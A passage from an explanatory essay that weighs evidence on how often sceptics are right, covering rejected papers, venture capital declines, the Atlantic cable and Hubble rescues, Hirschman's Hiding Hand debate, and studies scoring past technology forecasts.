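There are two reasons for caution about Huang's result. First, he could calculate the measure for only 62% of the submissions, and the papers he could not find in a citation database were mostly rejected ones that had never been posted online. Those were probably the weakest of the rejected papers, so leaving them out makes rejected papers as a group look better. Second, the measure identifies highly cited papers fairly well, but it placed one winner of the conference's best-paper award in the bottom third of all papers. Reviewers may also be better at predicting whether a paper will be useful than whether it will take the field in a new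 direction, which would reconcile Huang's result with the findings from medicine and economics.

Some of the noise comes from the reviewers. Huang cites an experiment at NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, in which two committees independently judged the same 166 submissions and disagreed on 25.9% of them. A borderline paper can therefore be accepted or become a "rejected masterpiece" depending on who reviews it.

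*ReviewGuard* (2026), which presents an AI system for rating submissions, gives examples of rejected papers that later became popular. One is MMBench, a test for AI models that interpret images. Human reviewers gave it an average score of 5.25, and it later gathered 1,618 citations. *ReviewGuard* warns that such examples do not prove the original reviews were mistaken.

### Start-ups that investors declined

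Venture capital firms, which buy shares in young companies, reject an even larger share of what they see. According to Lyonnet and Stern (2025), the average firm considers 200 companies for every four it invests in. A firm that chose at random would, on average, reject 98% of the future successes it considered.

Bessemer Venture Partners publishes *The Anti-Portfolio*, a humorous list of companies it could have invested in, each of which "later blossomed into a tremendously successful company." According to Fortune (2016), Bessemer passed on eBay because of the goods on sale ("Stamps? Coins? Comic books?") and on Facebook because a rival, Friendster, already existed. It objected that Apple's shares were "outrageously expensive," which is a doubt about the price, not the computer. Like other collections of missed successes, the list cannot show whether Bessemer judged poorly, and the firm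 has prospered despite these misses.

Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014), in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, obtained the records of another large and successful firm, whose partners had scored each company when they first invested in it. Those scores had a correlation of only 0.1 with the eventual return, and companies that did extremely well had received much the same scores as companies that failed. But the sample includes only companies the firm chose to fund. The partners' judgement may have been most useful in rejecting weaker companies, which this sample leaves out.

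Investors have room to improve. Åstebro and Koehler cite a study in which 51 experienced venture capitalists predicted how young companies would fare. On average they were right between 17% and 40% of the time, depending on the conditions, while a simple formula that gave each factor equal weight was right 60% of the time.

To learn what the rejections were worth, researchers need the companies a firm declined as well as those it backed. Jang and Kaplan (2025), in *Venture Capital Start-up Selection*, obtained such records from a Chicago firm that considered 8,815 companies from 2015 to 2021. It studied 366 in depth, scoring their founders, market, product and prospects for a sale or further funding, and invested in 114. Jang and Kaplan then used Pitchbook, a commercial database, to see how much venture capital each company had raised by March 2024. These are the results after removing companies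 that the firm turned down only because they were outside its region, the American Midwest:

| The firm's decision | Companies | Raised over $1 million | Raised over $10 million | Raised over $25 million | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined without scoring | 5,041 | 24% | 7% | 3% | 56% |
| Scored, then declined | 244 | 61% | 15% | 5% | 32% |
| Invested | 114 | 88% | 32% | 13% | 26% |

Raising a large sum does not mean a start-up makes money, but it is a reasonable sign of success. Among the firm's own investments, 10 of the 13 that raised at least $25 million were worth more than three times what the firm had paid, compared with 8 of the 73 that raised less.

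With a $25 million threshold for success, about 15 of the 114 companies the firm backed succeeded, as did roughly 160 (3%) of the 5,285 it declined. The firm therefore turned down about nine in ten of the successful companies it saw. But it turned down 98% of all the companies, and those it backed succeeded about four times as often as those it declined.

The firm might have caused some of that difference by investing. Jang and Kaplan think this explains only a small part of it, because the firm's first investment averaged only about $110,000 and it gave little help with running the companies. Also, 61% of the companies the firm scored and then declined raised more than $1 million elsewhere. Start-ups are therefore a better test of sceptics than public projects, which usually have only one possible funder.

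The firm noted its main reason for passing on most companies, and outcomes varied with the reason. It called 719 companies uninteresting, and 61% of those failed. Companies it criticised for their business model, market or competition were also less likely than others to raise large sums. But companies it declined because the price was too high were more likely than others to raise at least $10 million or $25 million. A high price meant that other investors had already seen promise in them. Counting every refusal as scepticism about the business would therefore include refusals over price, and 911 cases where the firm simply thought it was too early.

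A low score for the founders predicted trouble raising the first $1 million but was a weak predictor of which start-ups would raise $10 million or more. Scores for the product predicted those larger successes better.

### The rates side by side

The table gives success rates from the samples that include both doubted and backed cases. For the medical papers, success means being among the 14 most cited. The start-up figures are approximate because they come from rounded percentages.

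| Sample | What counted as success | Share of all cases doubted | Base rate | Success rate of the doubted | Success rate of the backed | Doubted share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian inventions, 1989–93 | Any sales | 74% | 11% | 3.6% | 30% | 25% |
| Canadian inventions, 1994–2001 | Any sales | 84% | 9% | 6.7% | 18% | 65% |
| Manuscripts at three medical journals | Among the 14 most cited | 94% | 1.4% | 1.5% | 0% | 100% |
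| Start-ups seen by a Chicago firm | Raised over $25 million | 98% | 3% | 3% | 13% | 92% |

Anecdotes draw on the figures in the last column, which mostly rise with the share of cases that the judges doubted. They therefore depend more on how selective the judges were than on how accurate they were.

When judges reject nearly everything, the success rate of the cases they reject is also a poor guide to their skill, because those cases are almost the whole sample and their success rate has to be close to the base rate. The companies the Chicago firm rejected had a 3% success rate, which makes its doubts look worthless compared with the 3% base rate but useful compared with the 13% rate for the companies it backed. A refusal from such a firm is weak evidence against a company, because the firm refuses almost everyone, while its approval is much stronger evidence in a company's favour.

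The base rates can't be compared across rows because they use different definitions of success. Selling a single gadget is much easier than raising $25 million, and the 1.4% for manuscripts results from defining success as the top 14 out of 1,008.

### What the samples cannot show about very large successes

A defender of a new technology can accept these figures but object that they concern kitchen gadgets and software companies. Åstebro and Michela do report, in *Predictors of the Survival of Innovations*, that 47% of the inventions the Canadian centre reviewed were consumer products and only 6% were high technology. They also count 50 inventions on the market, while Åstebro and Koehler count 60 from almost the same number of ideas in 1989–93, so the base rate is uncertain by a percentage point or two.

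The greater difficulty is that very large successes are too rare to be likely in samples of this size. If one idea in 100,000 is as important as the personal computer, the chance that the 559 ideas of 1989–93 included one is about half of 1%, and the chance for all 13,000 that the centre evaluated is about 12%. Finding none would therefore be almost no evidence about whether experts tend to reject such ideas. Even if none of the 411 discouraged ideas became a very large success, the true rate of such successes among ideas like them could be as high as one in 140.

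The start-up records have the same limit. Fourteen Midwestern companies reached a valuation of at least $1 billion after 2017, and the Chicago firm had looked at six of them, too few to give a useful rate whatever it decided. As with smaller sums, a larger share of the companies the firm backed raised over $50 million (4%, against 2% and 1% of those it declined), but the differences could easily be chance.

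Yet the largest successes matter most when verdicts are scored by the value gained or lost. Kerr and colleagues calculated that 55% of American start-ups that first received venture capital between 1985 and 2009 closed at a loss, while 6% returned more than five times the investment and produced about half of all the money returned. Someone could judge most of the other 94% correctly and still do badly by doubting too many of the 6%.

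Doubt might be less informative about which ideas will become the biggest successes. The most unusual ideas have few precedents to compare them with, and extreme results often need extreme luck, which no judge can foresee. The medical journals accepted none of the 14 most cited papers, which fits this explanation but fits chance almost as well. A proper test would need far more cases. If one idea in a thousand became a huge success, showing reliably that doubted ideas did so only half as often would take records of about 25,000 doubted ideas, nearly twice as many as the Canadian centre evaluated in 24 years.

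## Large projects that began badly

Some of the harshest criticism of a project comes after the money is spent and it has failed publicly. Its defenders then often cite other projects that recovered. The first transatlantic telegraph cable and the Hubble Space Telescope are two of the best examples, because critics were right about both failures but later work still made each project worthwhile. Several researchers have tried to measure how often large projects recover this way, with conflicting results.

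### The Atlantic cable

In 1856 Cyrus Field, an American paper merchant, and his British partners raised £350,000 from private investors for a telegraph cable of about 2,000 miles between Ireland and Newfoundland. At the time, news crossed the ocean by ship, which took ten days or more. The son of the cable's engineer later wrote that George Airy, Britain's Astronomer Royal, had thought it mathematically impossible to lay a cable safely at such great depths. Henry David Thoreau's doubt is better documented, since he joked in *Walden* (1854) that the first news to come through might be that "the Princess Adelaide has the whooping cough."

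The transatlantic telegraph cable snapped in 1857 and again several times in June 1858, before two ships connected the continents that August. New York celebrated with fireworks. Queen Victoria's 98-word greeting to President Buchanan took about 16 hours to get through. By early September the cable had stopped working, and a Boston newspaper asked whether the whole thing had been a humbug. The company's electrician, Wildman Whitehouse, had tried to force signals through the cable with around 2,000 volts, which probably destroyed insulation that was already faulty.

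But the cable had proved useful. One of its last messages cancelled orders for British regiments in Canada to sail, which saved the government about £50,000, a seventh of what the company had raised.

The slowness also had a known cause. One of the company's directors, the physicist William Thomson (later Lord Kelvin), had worked out that a signal's delay depends on the cable's electrical resistance multiplied by the charge it absorbs. Both grow with length, so doubling the length quadruples the delay. A thicker copper core lowers the resistance, and thicker insulation lowers the charge. Whitehouse disputed Thomson's analysis, and the company used a thin core.

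A lasting connection took eight years. A joint inquiry by the government and the company reported in 1861 that only about 3,000 of the 11,000 miles of undersea cable laid so far were working, and recommended better ways to make and test it. Engineers then nearly tripled the copper and increased the insulation by half. In 1865 the *Great Eastern*, by far the largest ship afloat, set out with the new cable, which broke about two-thirds of the way across. Field's group formed another company with £600,000 and tried again, and on 27 July 1866 the ship reached Newfoundland. Weeks later the crew hooked the 1865 cable from more than two miles down and completed it too. The new line carried about eight words a minute, some 80 times the speed of the Queen's greeting, and customers paid £20 for a message of twenty words.

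In September 1858, critics were right to say that the money spent on the first transatlantic telegraph cable was lost. The 1866 cable was a new one with a different design, and its investors had a claim on the revenue before those who had paid for the failed cable. Its success proved wrong only the critics who had concluded that no transatlantic cable could work.

### The Hubble telescope

Hubble came closer to a true rescue, because astronauts repaired the original machine. Congress removed the telescope's planning money in 1974, then approved the project in 1977 after NASA had shrunk the main mirror from 3 metres to 2.4 and found European partners. When the telescope launched in April 1990, years late, NASA had spent about $1.5 billion. That was roughly three times its original estimate, though inflation explains part of the rise.

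Two months after the Hubble Space Telescope's launch in April 1990, NASA announced that it could not focus properly. The mirror was too flat at its edge by about two thousandths of a millimetre, so only about 15% of a star's light reached the sharp central spot, instead of the planned 70%. *Newsweek* put "NASA's $1.5 Billion Blunder" on its cover, and Senator Barbara Mikulski, whose subcommittee controlled NASA's budget, called the telescope a "techno-turkey." An official investigation traced the fault to a testing device in which a lens was 1.3 millimetres out of place. Two cruder tests had revealed the problem before launch, but the manufacturer had trusted the faulty device because it was supposed to be more precise.

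The same investigation made the repair possible. The device was still in the factory, so engineers could measure the error it had caused in the mirror. Because the mirror had been polished smoothly and precisely to the wrong shape, small mirrors with the opposite error could cancel the fault. NASA had also designed the telescope so that astronauts could service it, and was already building a replacement for its main camera. In December 1993 a shuttle crew made five spacewalks to install that camera, which had the correction built in, and a box of small corrective mirrors for the other instruments. The mission cost about $630 million including the flight, or about 40% of what the telescope had cost to build. In January 1994 Mikulski announced that the trouble with Hubble was over.

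Astronomers have since used Hubble to help establish the age of the universe and the acceleration of its expansion. Nobody can put a convincing price on those findings, but few people still call Hubble a waste. The critics of 1990 were mostly right about the telescope's flaw, but they wrongly treated it as permanent.

### Ignorance as an advantage

Congress had hesitated over Hubble at a third of its eventual price, and might well have refused it at the full price. The economist Albert Hirschman thought this happened often enough to deserve a name. *The principle of the hiding hand* (Hirschman, 1967) begins with a paper mill in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh. The Karnaphuli mill opened in 1953 to make pulp from the region's bamboo, which supplied about 85% of its raw material. A few years later the bamboo flowered, which it does once every 50 to 70 years, and then died. The dead stems fell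 apart on the way down the river, and the new shoots needed years to grow.

The managers imported pulp for a while, which was expensive. They then set up a network to collect bamboo from villages across the country by boat, cut other timber, and planted six square miles with fast-growing species as an experiment. Hirschman thought the mill might end up with a more varied supply than its planners had intended. He argued that they would probably never have built it if they had foreseen the trouble.

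Hirschman explained such rescues by two errors that offset each other. Planners underestimate how hard a project will be, but they also underestimate their own ability to solve problems, because creativity always comes as a surprise. A planner who foresaw the difficulties but not the solutions would turn down good projects. Hirschman called whatever conceals the difficulties the Hiding Hand, a play on Adam Smith's invisible hand. In 1952 the economic historian John Sawyer had noticed something similar in American ventures of the early nineteenth century. Some survived huge cost overruns because their promoters had also underestimated demand.

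A project is also more likely to survive if its difficulties stay hidden until people have committed so much money and prestige that they will fight to save it. Hirschman compared two British colonial schemes in East Africa. The Groundnut Scheme, a plan to grow peanuts, ran into trouble within a few years, and officials abandoned it. The Owen Falls hydroelectric station in Uganda also struggled because the industry it was meant to supply never came, but its managers built lines to Kenya and to smaller towns until they had enough customers. Hirschman admitted that the station's survival didn't prove it had been a good investment.

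If Hirschman was right, a sceptic can correctly predict that a project will cost far more than promised and still do harm by stopping it. This challenges sceptics more seriously than a list of their mistaken predictions does, but it also appeals to people who have a budget to defend. In 2013 Willie Brown, a former mayor of San Francisco, responded to a transit terminal running about $300 million over budget by writing that in civic projects "the first budget is really just a down payment."

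### Counting the rescues

Hirschman had studied 11 projects financed by the World Bank. Half a century later, Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects at Oxford, tested Hirschman's idea in *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance* on 2,062 projects built in 104 countries between 1927 and 2013. He and his colleagues had spent twenty years collecting the data from accounts, audits, questionnaires and interviews, and had rejected about a quarter of the cost figures and half of the benefit figures as unreliable.

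For each project he divided the actual costs and benefits by the forecasts at the time of the decision to build. Costs were construction costs adjusted for inflation. Benefits were measured by use in the first year, such as traffic on a road or electricity from a dam. He reasoned that if the Hiding Hand were typical, benefits would usually exceed their forecasts by more than costs did. The table shows the averages, with the number of projects in brackets. The last column is a rough estimate, based on his figures, of the benefits planners must have forecast per dollar of cost for the average project to break even.

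| Type of project | Cost compared with forecast | First-year use compared with forecast | Promised benefit per dollar needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dams | +96% (243) | −11% (84) | $2.20 |
| Bus rapid transit | +41% (6) | −58% (4) | $3.40 |
| Rail | +40% (264) | −34% (74) | $2.10 |
| Tunnels | +36% (48) | −19% (23) | $1.70 |
| Power plants | +36% (100) | −6% (23) | $1.40 |
| Buildings | +36% (24) | −1% (20) | $1.40 |
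| Bridges | +32% (49) | −4% (26) | $1.40 |
| Roads | +24% (869) | −4% (532) | $1.30 |

On average, every type of project cost more than forecast, and none attracted more use than forecast. The average railway cost 40% more than planned and carried 34% fewer passengers, so each dollar bought less than half the travel promised. The Human Genome Project was unusual in coming close to its budget.

A sceptic who predicts an overrun will usually be right, but an overrun alone doesn't make a project a boondoggle. Going by the last column, an average road forecast to return $2 of benefits per dollar would still have returned about $1.55, while an average railway with the same forecast would have returned about 94 cents.

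Flyvbjerg had figures for both costs and benefits for only 327 of the projects. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein (2015), in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand*, sorted these into two groups. In benevolent cases, benefits exceeded their forecast by more than costs did, as Hirschman had described. Denmark's Great Belt bridge, for example, cost 45% more than planned, but its benefits were 90% higher. In malevolent cases, benefits did not exceed their forecast by more than costs did, because planners had been too optimistic about both. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein blame ignorance, wishful thinking, and promoters who deliberately make a proposal look good to win funding. Only about 72 of the 327 projects (22%) were benevolent. Flyvbjerg also found that a few great rescues did not outweigh the many disappointments.

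Hirschman had expected planners to need the Hiding Hand less as they gained experience. Flyvbjerg found no change over time in cost overruns across 1,271 projects with known opening dates. Benefit shortfalls grew by about half a percentage point a year. But in the smaller group of 327 projects, cost overruns did shrink slightly.

### How Hirschman chose his cases

Flyvbjerg also charges that Hirschman picked successes. The evidence comes mainly from Jeremy Adelman's 2013 biography, which draws on Hirschman's notes and letters. Many of the project managers Hirschman interviewed told him that their projects had failed, but he kept looking for something good in them. When a colleague pointed out that his analysis was one-sided, Hirschman privately agreed that he had wanted "to emphasize unexpected successes." He didn't tell his readers this, and he didn't admit to a hidden agenda of celebrating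 development until 1995.

This was selection on the outcome, and one of his two stated rules for choosing projects added to the problem. Each of the 11 projects needed a history that included several years of operation, which ruled out any that collapsed early, such as the Groundnut Scheme.

Even the paper mill is a doubtful success. It kept its place in the market for about forty years and then became a burden on the state, so its record can support either side. One of Hirschman's own defenders, quoted in Flyvbjerg's *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand* (2018), called it "a disastrous development failure," which is too simple. According to Hasan's *Is Karnaphuli Paper Mills going bust?* (2019), the mill held a good share of the market until the 1990s, then lost it to private companies, and its losses mounted. BSS, Bangladesh's state news agency, gives a production target of only 3,500 tonnes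 for 2025–26. In August 2026 the head of the state corporation that owns the mill promised not to close it, according to The Daily Observer's *Govt plans to raise KPM production* (2026).

### Whether the test was fair

Lavagnon Ika, who teaches project management at the University of Ottawa, replied in *Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance* (2018) that Flyvbjerg had misrepresented the idea he was criticising. Ika argued that the Hiding Hand concerns difficulties and the creativity that overcomes them, and that a comparison of costs with benefits does not examine what happens in between. He found it ironic to refute the idea with cost–benefit analysis, since Hirschman had meant it as a challenge to that method. Lepenies, in *Statistical Tests as a Hindrance to Understanding* (2018), also found fault with Flyvbjerg's test rather than with Hirschman's principle.

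Hirschman's wording gives his defenders some support. Flyvbjerg relies on a sentence in the book version saying that people "typically" take on new tasks because the tasks look easier than they are. That sentence is about why people start projects, not how the projects end. In the article, Hirschman wrote that people who run into unexpected difficulties attack them "and sometimes even succeed." He also warned that planners who depend on the Hiding Hand are more likely to make major errors. But he called the Hiding Hand a general principle, and it is useful to someone choosing projects only if rescues are reasonably common, so Flyvbjerg was justified in counting them.

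Neither side has tested the other half of the theory, that planners would have refused good projects if they had known the truth. Testing it would require data on rejected proposals. Ika's favourite example is the Rideau Canal in Ontario. Its builder, Colonel John By, discovered after he started in 1826 that he needed dams as well as locks, and the project went badly over budget. Ika says in Telfer School of Management's *Over-optimism in project management* (2018) that By would probably never have undertaken it if he had known. The canal is now a World Heritage Site, but its planners promised a safe supply route from Montreal to Kingston, so its present fame doesn't show that the original decision was sound.

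Another objection is that first-year traffic is a poor measure of benefits that may last a century. A first-year measure would have missed Hubble's recovery, since astronauts repaired the telescope in its fourth year. Flyvbjerg answers that data on later years are rare, and that where they exist, projects that start below forecast tend to stay there. More than five years after the Channel Tunnel opened, it carried only 45% of the train passengers forecast for its first year. In reply to those who expect wider economic benefits to make up the difference, he cites the transport economist Roger Vickerman, who found that such benefits typically add 10 to 20%, and not to every project. Adding 20% to the average railway's benefits would raise them from 66% of the forecast to 79%, still far too little to offset a 40% cost overrun.

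Ika also produced his own count by asking World Bank supervisors to recall a project they knew and rate it on seven-point scales. Of 161 projects, 13% (about 21) had gone badly in execution but succeeded in the end, while 3.1% (5) had failed both in execution and in the end. Flyvbjerg objected that people remember their own projects favourably, and that Ika had counted four of the seven points as success and only three as failure, so even random answers would favour success.

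The second objection explains little of Ika's result. Random answers on two such scales would put 24% of projects in the first group and 18% in the second, a ratio of four to three, but Ika found a ratio of four to one. The first objection is much stronger, because the same answers imply that about 84% of the projects went well in execution, which is hard to reconcile with studies that measured actual costs.

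### Dams that paid off

Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins (2023) made a better challenge to Flyvbjerg in *A Test of Hirschman's Hiding Hand Principle in World Bank-Financed Hydropower Projects*. They studied 43 dams completed between 1977 and 2015 for which they could calculate costs and benefits both before and after construction. They valued each dam's electricity over 40 years at what it would have cost to build and run fossil-fuel plants instead. They counted a dam as a success if these benefits exceeded its costs after discounting future years.

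The reported percentages imply these numbers:

| | Paid for itself | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% over budget | 14 (33%), "benevolent" | 9 (21%), "malevolent" |
| Not significantly over budget | 18 | 2 |

Most of the dams that went over budget still paid for themselves. These 14 dams gained $11.3 billion in total, while the other nine lost $2.3 billion. But cost overruns were a bad sign, since 90% of the dams that stayed near their budgets paid for themselves, compared with 61% of those that went over.

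The sample is small. If rescue and failure were equally likely, 23 over-budget dams would split at least as unevenly as 14 to 9 about four times in ten. The results also don't show that managers' ingenuity saved the 14, as Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins say it did. A dam's electricity is worth more when the fuel it replaces is more expensive, so higher oil prices make a dam look better even if nobody solved a problem. Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins also caution that the World Bank assesses projects more carefully than most funders, so dams that were assessed less carefully might be more likely to fail.

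### Why the counts disagree

| Study | Projects | How it measured benefits | Benevolent | Malevolent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flyvbjerg and Sunstein | 327 infrastructure projects | First-year use, compared with the forecast | 22% | 78% |
| Ika | 161 World Bank projects | Supervisors' recollections | 13% | 3% |
| Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins | 43 World Bank dams | Value of 40 years' electricity, compared with the cost | 33% | 21% |

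The studies differ most in how they define the terms. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein put every project into one group or the other, so a project that came in on budget but attracted 5% fewer users than forecast counts as malevolent. The other two studies put a project in either group only if it went wrong in execution, so their percentages do not add up to 100.

The studies also define success differently. Suppose planners promised $2 of benefits per dollar of cost, the benefits arrived as forecast, and costs rose by 30%. The project would return $1.54 per dollar. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein would call it malevolent because it did worse than promised, while Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins would call it benevolent because it was worth building.

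Different definitions don't explain all of the disagreement, however. When Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins applied Flyvbjerg's own test to the dams they studied, costs averaged 52% above forecast and benefits 89% above, though the difference was only weakly significant. Benefits from Flyvbjerg's dams averaged 11% below forecast. He counted electricity in the first year, while they estimated the money value of 40 years of it. The samples also differ. Their dams were all financed by the World Bank and in developing countries, where electricity is scarce and valuable. Most of Flyvbjerg's projects were in the United States and Europe, according to the blog Conversable Economist, which describes a later analysis of the same data. Critics have also accused Flyvbjerg of cherry-picking in an earlier study of transport costs.

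Mariani, Cellerino and colleagues reviewed the debate in *The C-BA method* (2025) and reported that both patterns occur and neither explains all projects. That is a fair description, but the evidence is not evenly balanced. Flyvbjerg studied by far the most projects, and his finding that large projects usually do worse than promised is well supported for transport. The dam study supports a narrower claim, that a project can run far over budget and still be worth its cost. Flyvbjerg's figures for roads are consistent with that claim.

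The decision to continue a failing project should depend on whether the remaining benefits will exceed the remaining costs, which none of these studies estimates. For Hubble in 1990, the choice was between keeping a blurred telescope and spending another $630 million for a sharp one, and the $1.5 billion already spent was irrelevant. Engineers could also identify the fault and test the remedy on the ground. The owners of a railway with a third fewer passengers than forecast usually have no such fault to repair. The managers of Owen Falls found new customers by sending electricity to Kenya, but a railway's owners can't move it to where the passengers are.

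## Do technology forecasters err towards doubt or towards hope?

The planners of railways and dams had reason to promise too much because they had projects to sell. People who forecast technology in general usually have less at stake in any one prediction. They err towards hope when a technology they predict comes late or never, and towards doubt when one they dismissed arrives or one they expected comes much sooner than they predicted. Several researchers have taken whole sets of old forecasts and scored every one they could, which is a fairer test than a collection of famous blunders.

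### Predictions made between 1890 and 1967

In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) compared predictions that Americans made in those years with what had happened since. Fewer than half had come true, even counting those still on their way to coming true. People with technical expertise did at most slightly better than others, and expertise in the particular subject made no difference. Forecasters predicted the effects of a technology less accurately than the technology itself.

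Unlike most later samples, Wise's includes predictions that things would stay as they were. Wise found no significant difference in accuracy between these and predictions of change. If forecasters had leaned strongly towards hope, their predictions of change should have failed more often, and if they had leaned strongly towards doubt, those predictions should have failed less often. Wise found neither pattern, although a test like this can miss a modest difference.

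The best-known set of forecasts comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, which lists 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), eight experts rated each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). About 45 of the 100 had an average rating of 2 or better, which counted as accurate. The highest-rated forecasts included the pervasive use of computers in business and direct satellite broadcasts to homes, while human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were rated near the bottom.

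About 80% of the forecasts for computers and communications were right, compared with 50% or less in each of the other eight fields. Albright suggests that computing was easier to predict because its capabilities were already rising and its costs falling steadily in 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend.

Kahn and Wiener were also too confident. They wrote that they would "probably agree with about 90–95 per cent" of the estimates, but fewer than half of the items on their main list came true. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, argues that they meant more than that most items had a good chance, because they gave odds of 17% to 83% to a separate list of 25 "less likely" innovations. The main list must therefore have rated above 83%.

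Their book also names ten "radical possibilities" that they did not expect by 2000, if ever. Albright scored only the hundred innovations they did expect, so his score does not measure how often their doubts were right.

### How close is close enough?

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) found that forecasters were as likely to name a date that was too early as one that was too late. It counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. About 38% of forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones. Forecasts based on numerical data were the most accurate about when something would happen, and experts' opinions about whether it would. Forecasts about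 computers and robots were more accurate than the rest.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that wanted to know how far to trust long-range forecasts, then paid the same research company to study forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) drew its forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, including *The Year 2000* and *The Limits to Growth*. Mullins's team could establish the outcomes of only 435 of the 761 forecasts that were clear enough to assess. Of those 435, 152 (35%) succeeded under the 30% rule. The success rate was 37% for technology, 41% for population and under 20% for the economy.

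In this sample, forecasts for more than 20 years ahead succeeded as often as forecasts for ten years ahead, which contradicts the earlier study. But the earlier study covered only technology and excluded forecasts of more than 20 years as outliers. The longer forecasts could also be less precise and still count as successes, because the 30% rule allows a ten-year forecast to miss by three years and a thirty-year forecast to miss by nine.

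The width of the window has a large effect on the result. Mullins calculated how often someone naming years at random would succeed, assuming that an event was equally likely in any of 59 years:

| Allowed error, as a share of the forecast's length | Success rate of random guesses |
|---|---|
| 10% | 8% |
| 30% | 21% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 100% | 60% |

A success rate of 35% is therefore better than guessing under the 30% rule and much worse than guessing under the 100% rule. Mullins concluded that every forecasting method beat random guesses, but her figures do not support this for expert opinion. Experts succeeded in 10 of 58 cases (17%), below the guesser's 21%, and her test showed only that the shortfall could be due to chance. Forecasts that extended measured trends did much better, at 49%.

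Mullins also found that forecasters were equally likely to be early or late, but this finding covers only the 236 events that happened. The other 187 forecasts in her analysis were left out because they had no arrival date to compare with the prediction. Yet a predicted invention that still hasn't appeared is the extreme case of a forecast that was too hopeful. If a forecaster predicted ten inventions, and five arrived on time and five never arrived, the timing of the five arrivals would suggest no bias towards hope or doubt. Not all of the 187 forecasts were too hopeful, however, since many of the forecasts in the study concerned population or economic growth.

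Vague wording can also make forecasters look far too pessimistic. Mullins excluded 12 forecasts that had missed by more than 23 years. In nine of these, the event came long before the predicted date, and in five of the nine it had happened before anyone made the forecast. In 1964, for example, experts surveyed by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, predicted that soldiers would have a lightweight personal rocket weapon by 1984, but the bazooka dated from 1942. The experts presumably meant something new, and Mullins thought her researchers had probably misread forecasts like this. RAND's experts do appear cautious in her figures, where the predicted events that happened came about six years earlier than forecast on average, but misreadings may explain part of that.

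Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* gives more examples. The same experts expected reliable weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. They also expected "wide access" to a central data store by 1991, which could mean thousands of users or billions.

### Military technology, where the forecasters did well

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, reached a far more favourable result. They collected 81 forecasts for about 2020 from five works published in the 1990s, one of them a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts on a scale from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), each judging only those they felt qualified to assess, and the average score was 0.76.

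Kott and Perconti's test was easier to pass than the 30% rule. A forecast counted as true if, by 2020, any technologically advanced country had built and tested the system, put it on sale, or fielded it as an experiment. Systems that arrived early still counted, and nobody had to buy them in quantity. They chose this rule because armies often wait for a war before they deploy a new weapon. But under it, a forecast of nuclear-powered aircraft would have counted as true if a single one had flown, even if it was useless. The judges worked for the Army, and Kott and Perconti helped run its research laboratory, so they had some interest in showing that long-range forecasts can guide research spending.

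Accuracy again differed by field. Forecasts about sensors averaged 0.95, those about cyber and electronic warfare 0.94, and those about command systems 0.81. Forecasts about vehicles and aircraft averaged 0.66, and those about weapons fired at visible targets, including lasers and electromagnetic guns, averaged 0.50. Kott and Perconti (2025) repeat the overall figure for a NATO audience in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, giving it as "76% or better", depending on the definition of accuracy.

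### One list, several scores

Definitions matter just as much for commercial technology. *MIT Technology Review*'s annual lists of breakthroughs have included both flops and successes. In *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, Funk (2017) scored the first four lists, from 2001 and 2003 to 2005, by looking up sales of their 40 technologies, mostly for 2015. Seven, including "universal translation", were too vague to match with any market figures. Of the other 33, only data mining, smart power grids, biometrics and distributed storage had sales above $10 billion.

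His figures, and those for the military forecasts, give very different success rates depending on where the scorer draws the line:

| Forecasts | Rule for success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 33 breakthroughs | Sales of at least $100 million | 58% |
| 33 breakthroughs | Sales of at least $1 billion | 36% |
| 33 breakthroughs | Sales of at least $10 billion | 12% |
| 81 military forecasts | Judged more than half true | 73% |
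| 81 military forecasts | Judged at least half true | 81% |
| 81 military forecasts | Research still active and making progress | 89% |

A forecast's score also depends on when it is judged. Natural language processing, the technology behind today's chatbots, had sales of under $5 billion when Funk checked, so the magazine got little credit for choosing it in 2001.

In 1986, Conrad Berenson and Steven Schnaars, who later wrote *Megamistakes*, looked back at products and industries that the business press had expected to grow quickly, and judged that roughly half of the forecasts had failed.

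### Two readings of the futurists

Professional futurists and science-fiction writers have made hundreds of predictions, and critics disagree about how good they were. Karnofsky wrote *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* in reply to people who dismissed his argument that AI could make this the most important century because, they said, nobody can foresee the distant future. He paid Arb Research to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, whom he chose because they were famous for their fiction, not for having been right. Arb took predictions only from their non-fiction.

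Among predictions that could be clearly judged, Asimov got 23 of 52 right (44%), Clarke 129 of 277 (47%) and Heinlein 19 of 60 (32%). Counting the ambiguous ones as failures would lower Asimov's rate to 35%. The researchers also rated each prediction's difficulty by how far it departed from the conventional wisdom of its time. Asimov got 10 of his 21 difficult predictions right, and Heinlein got one of 17. Hindsight may have made the successful predictions seem easier than they were. Karnofsky calls the overall record mediocre but not hopeless.

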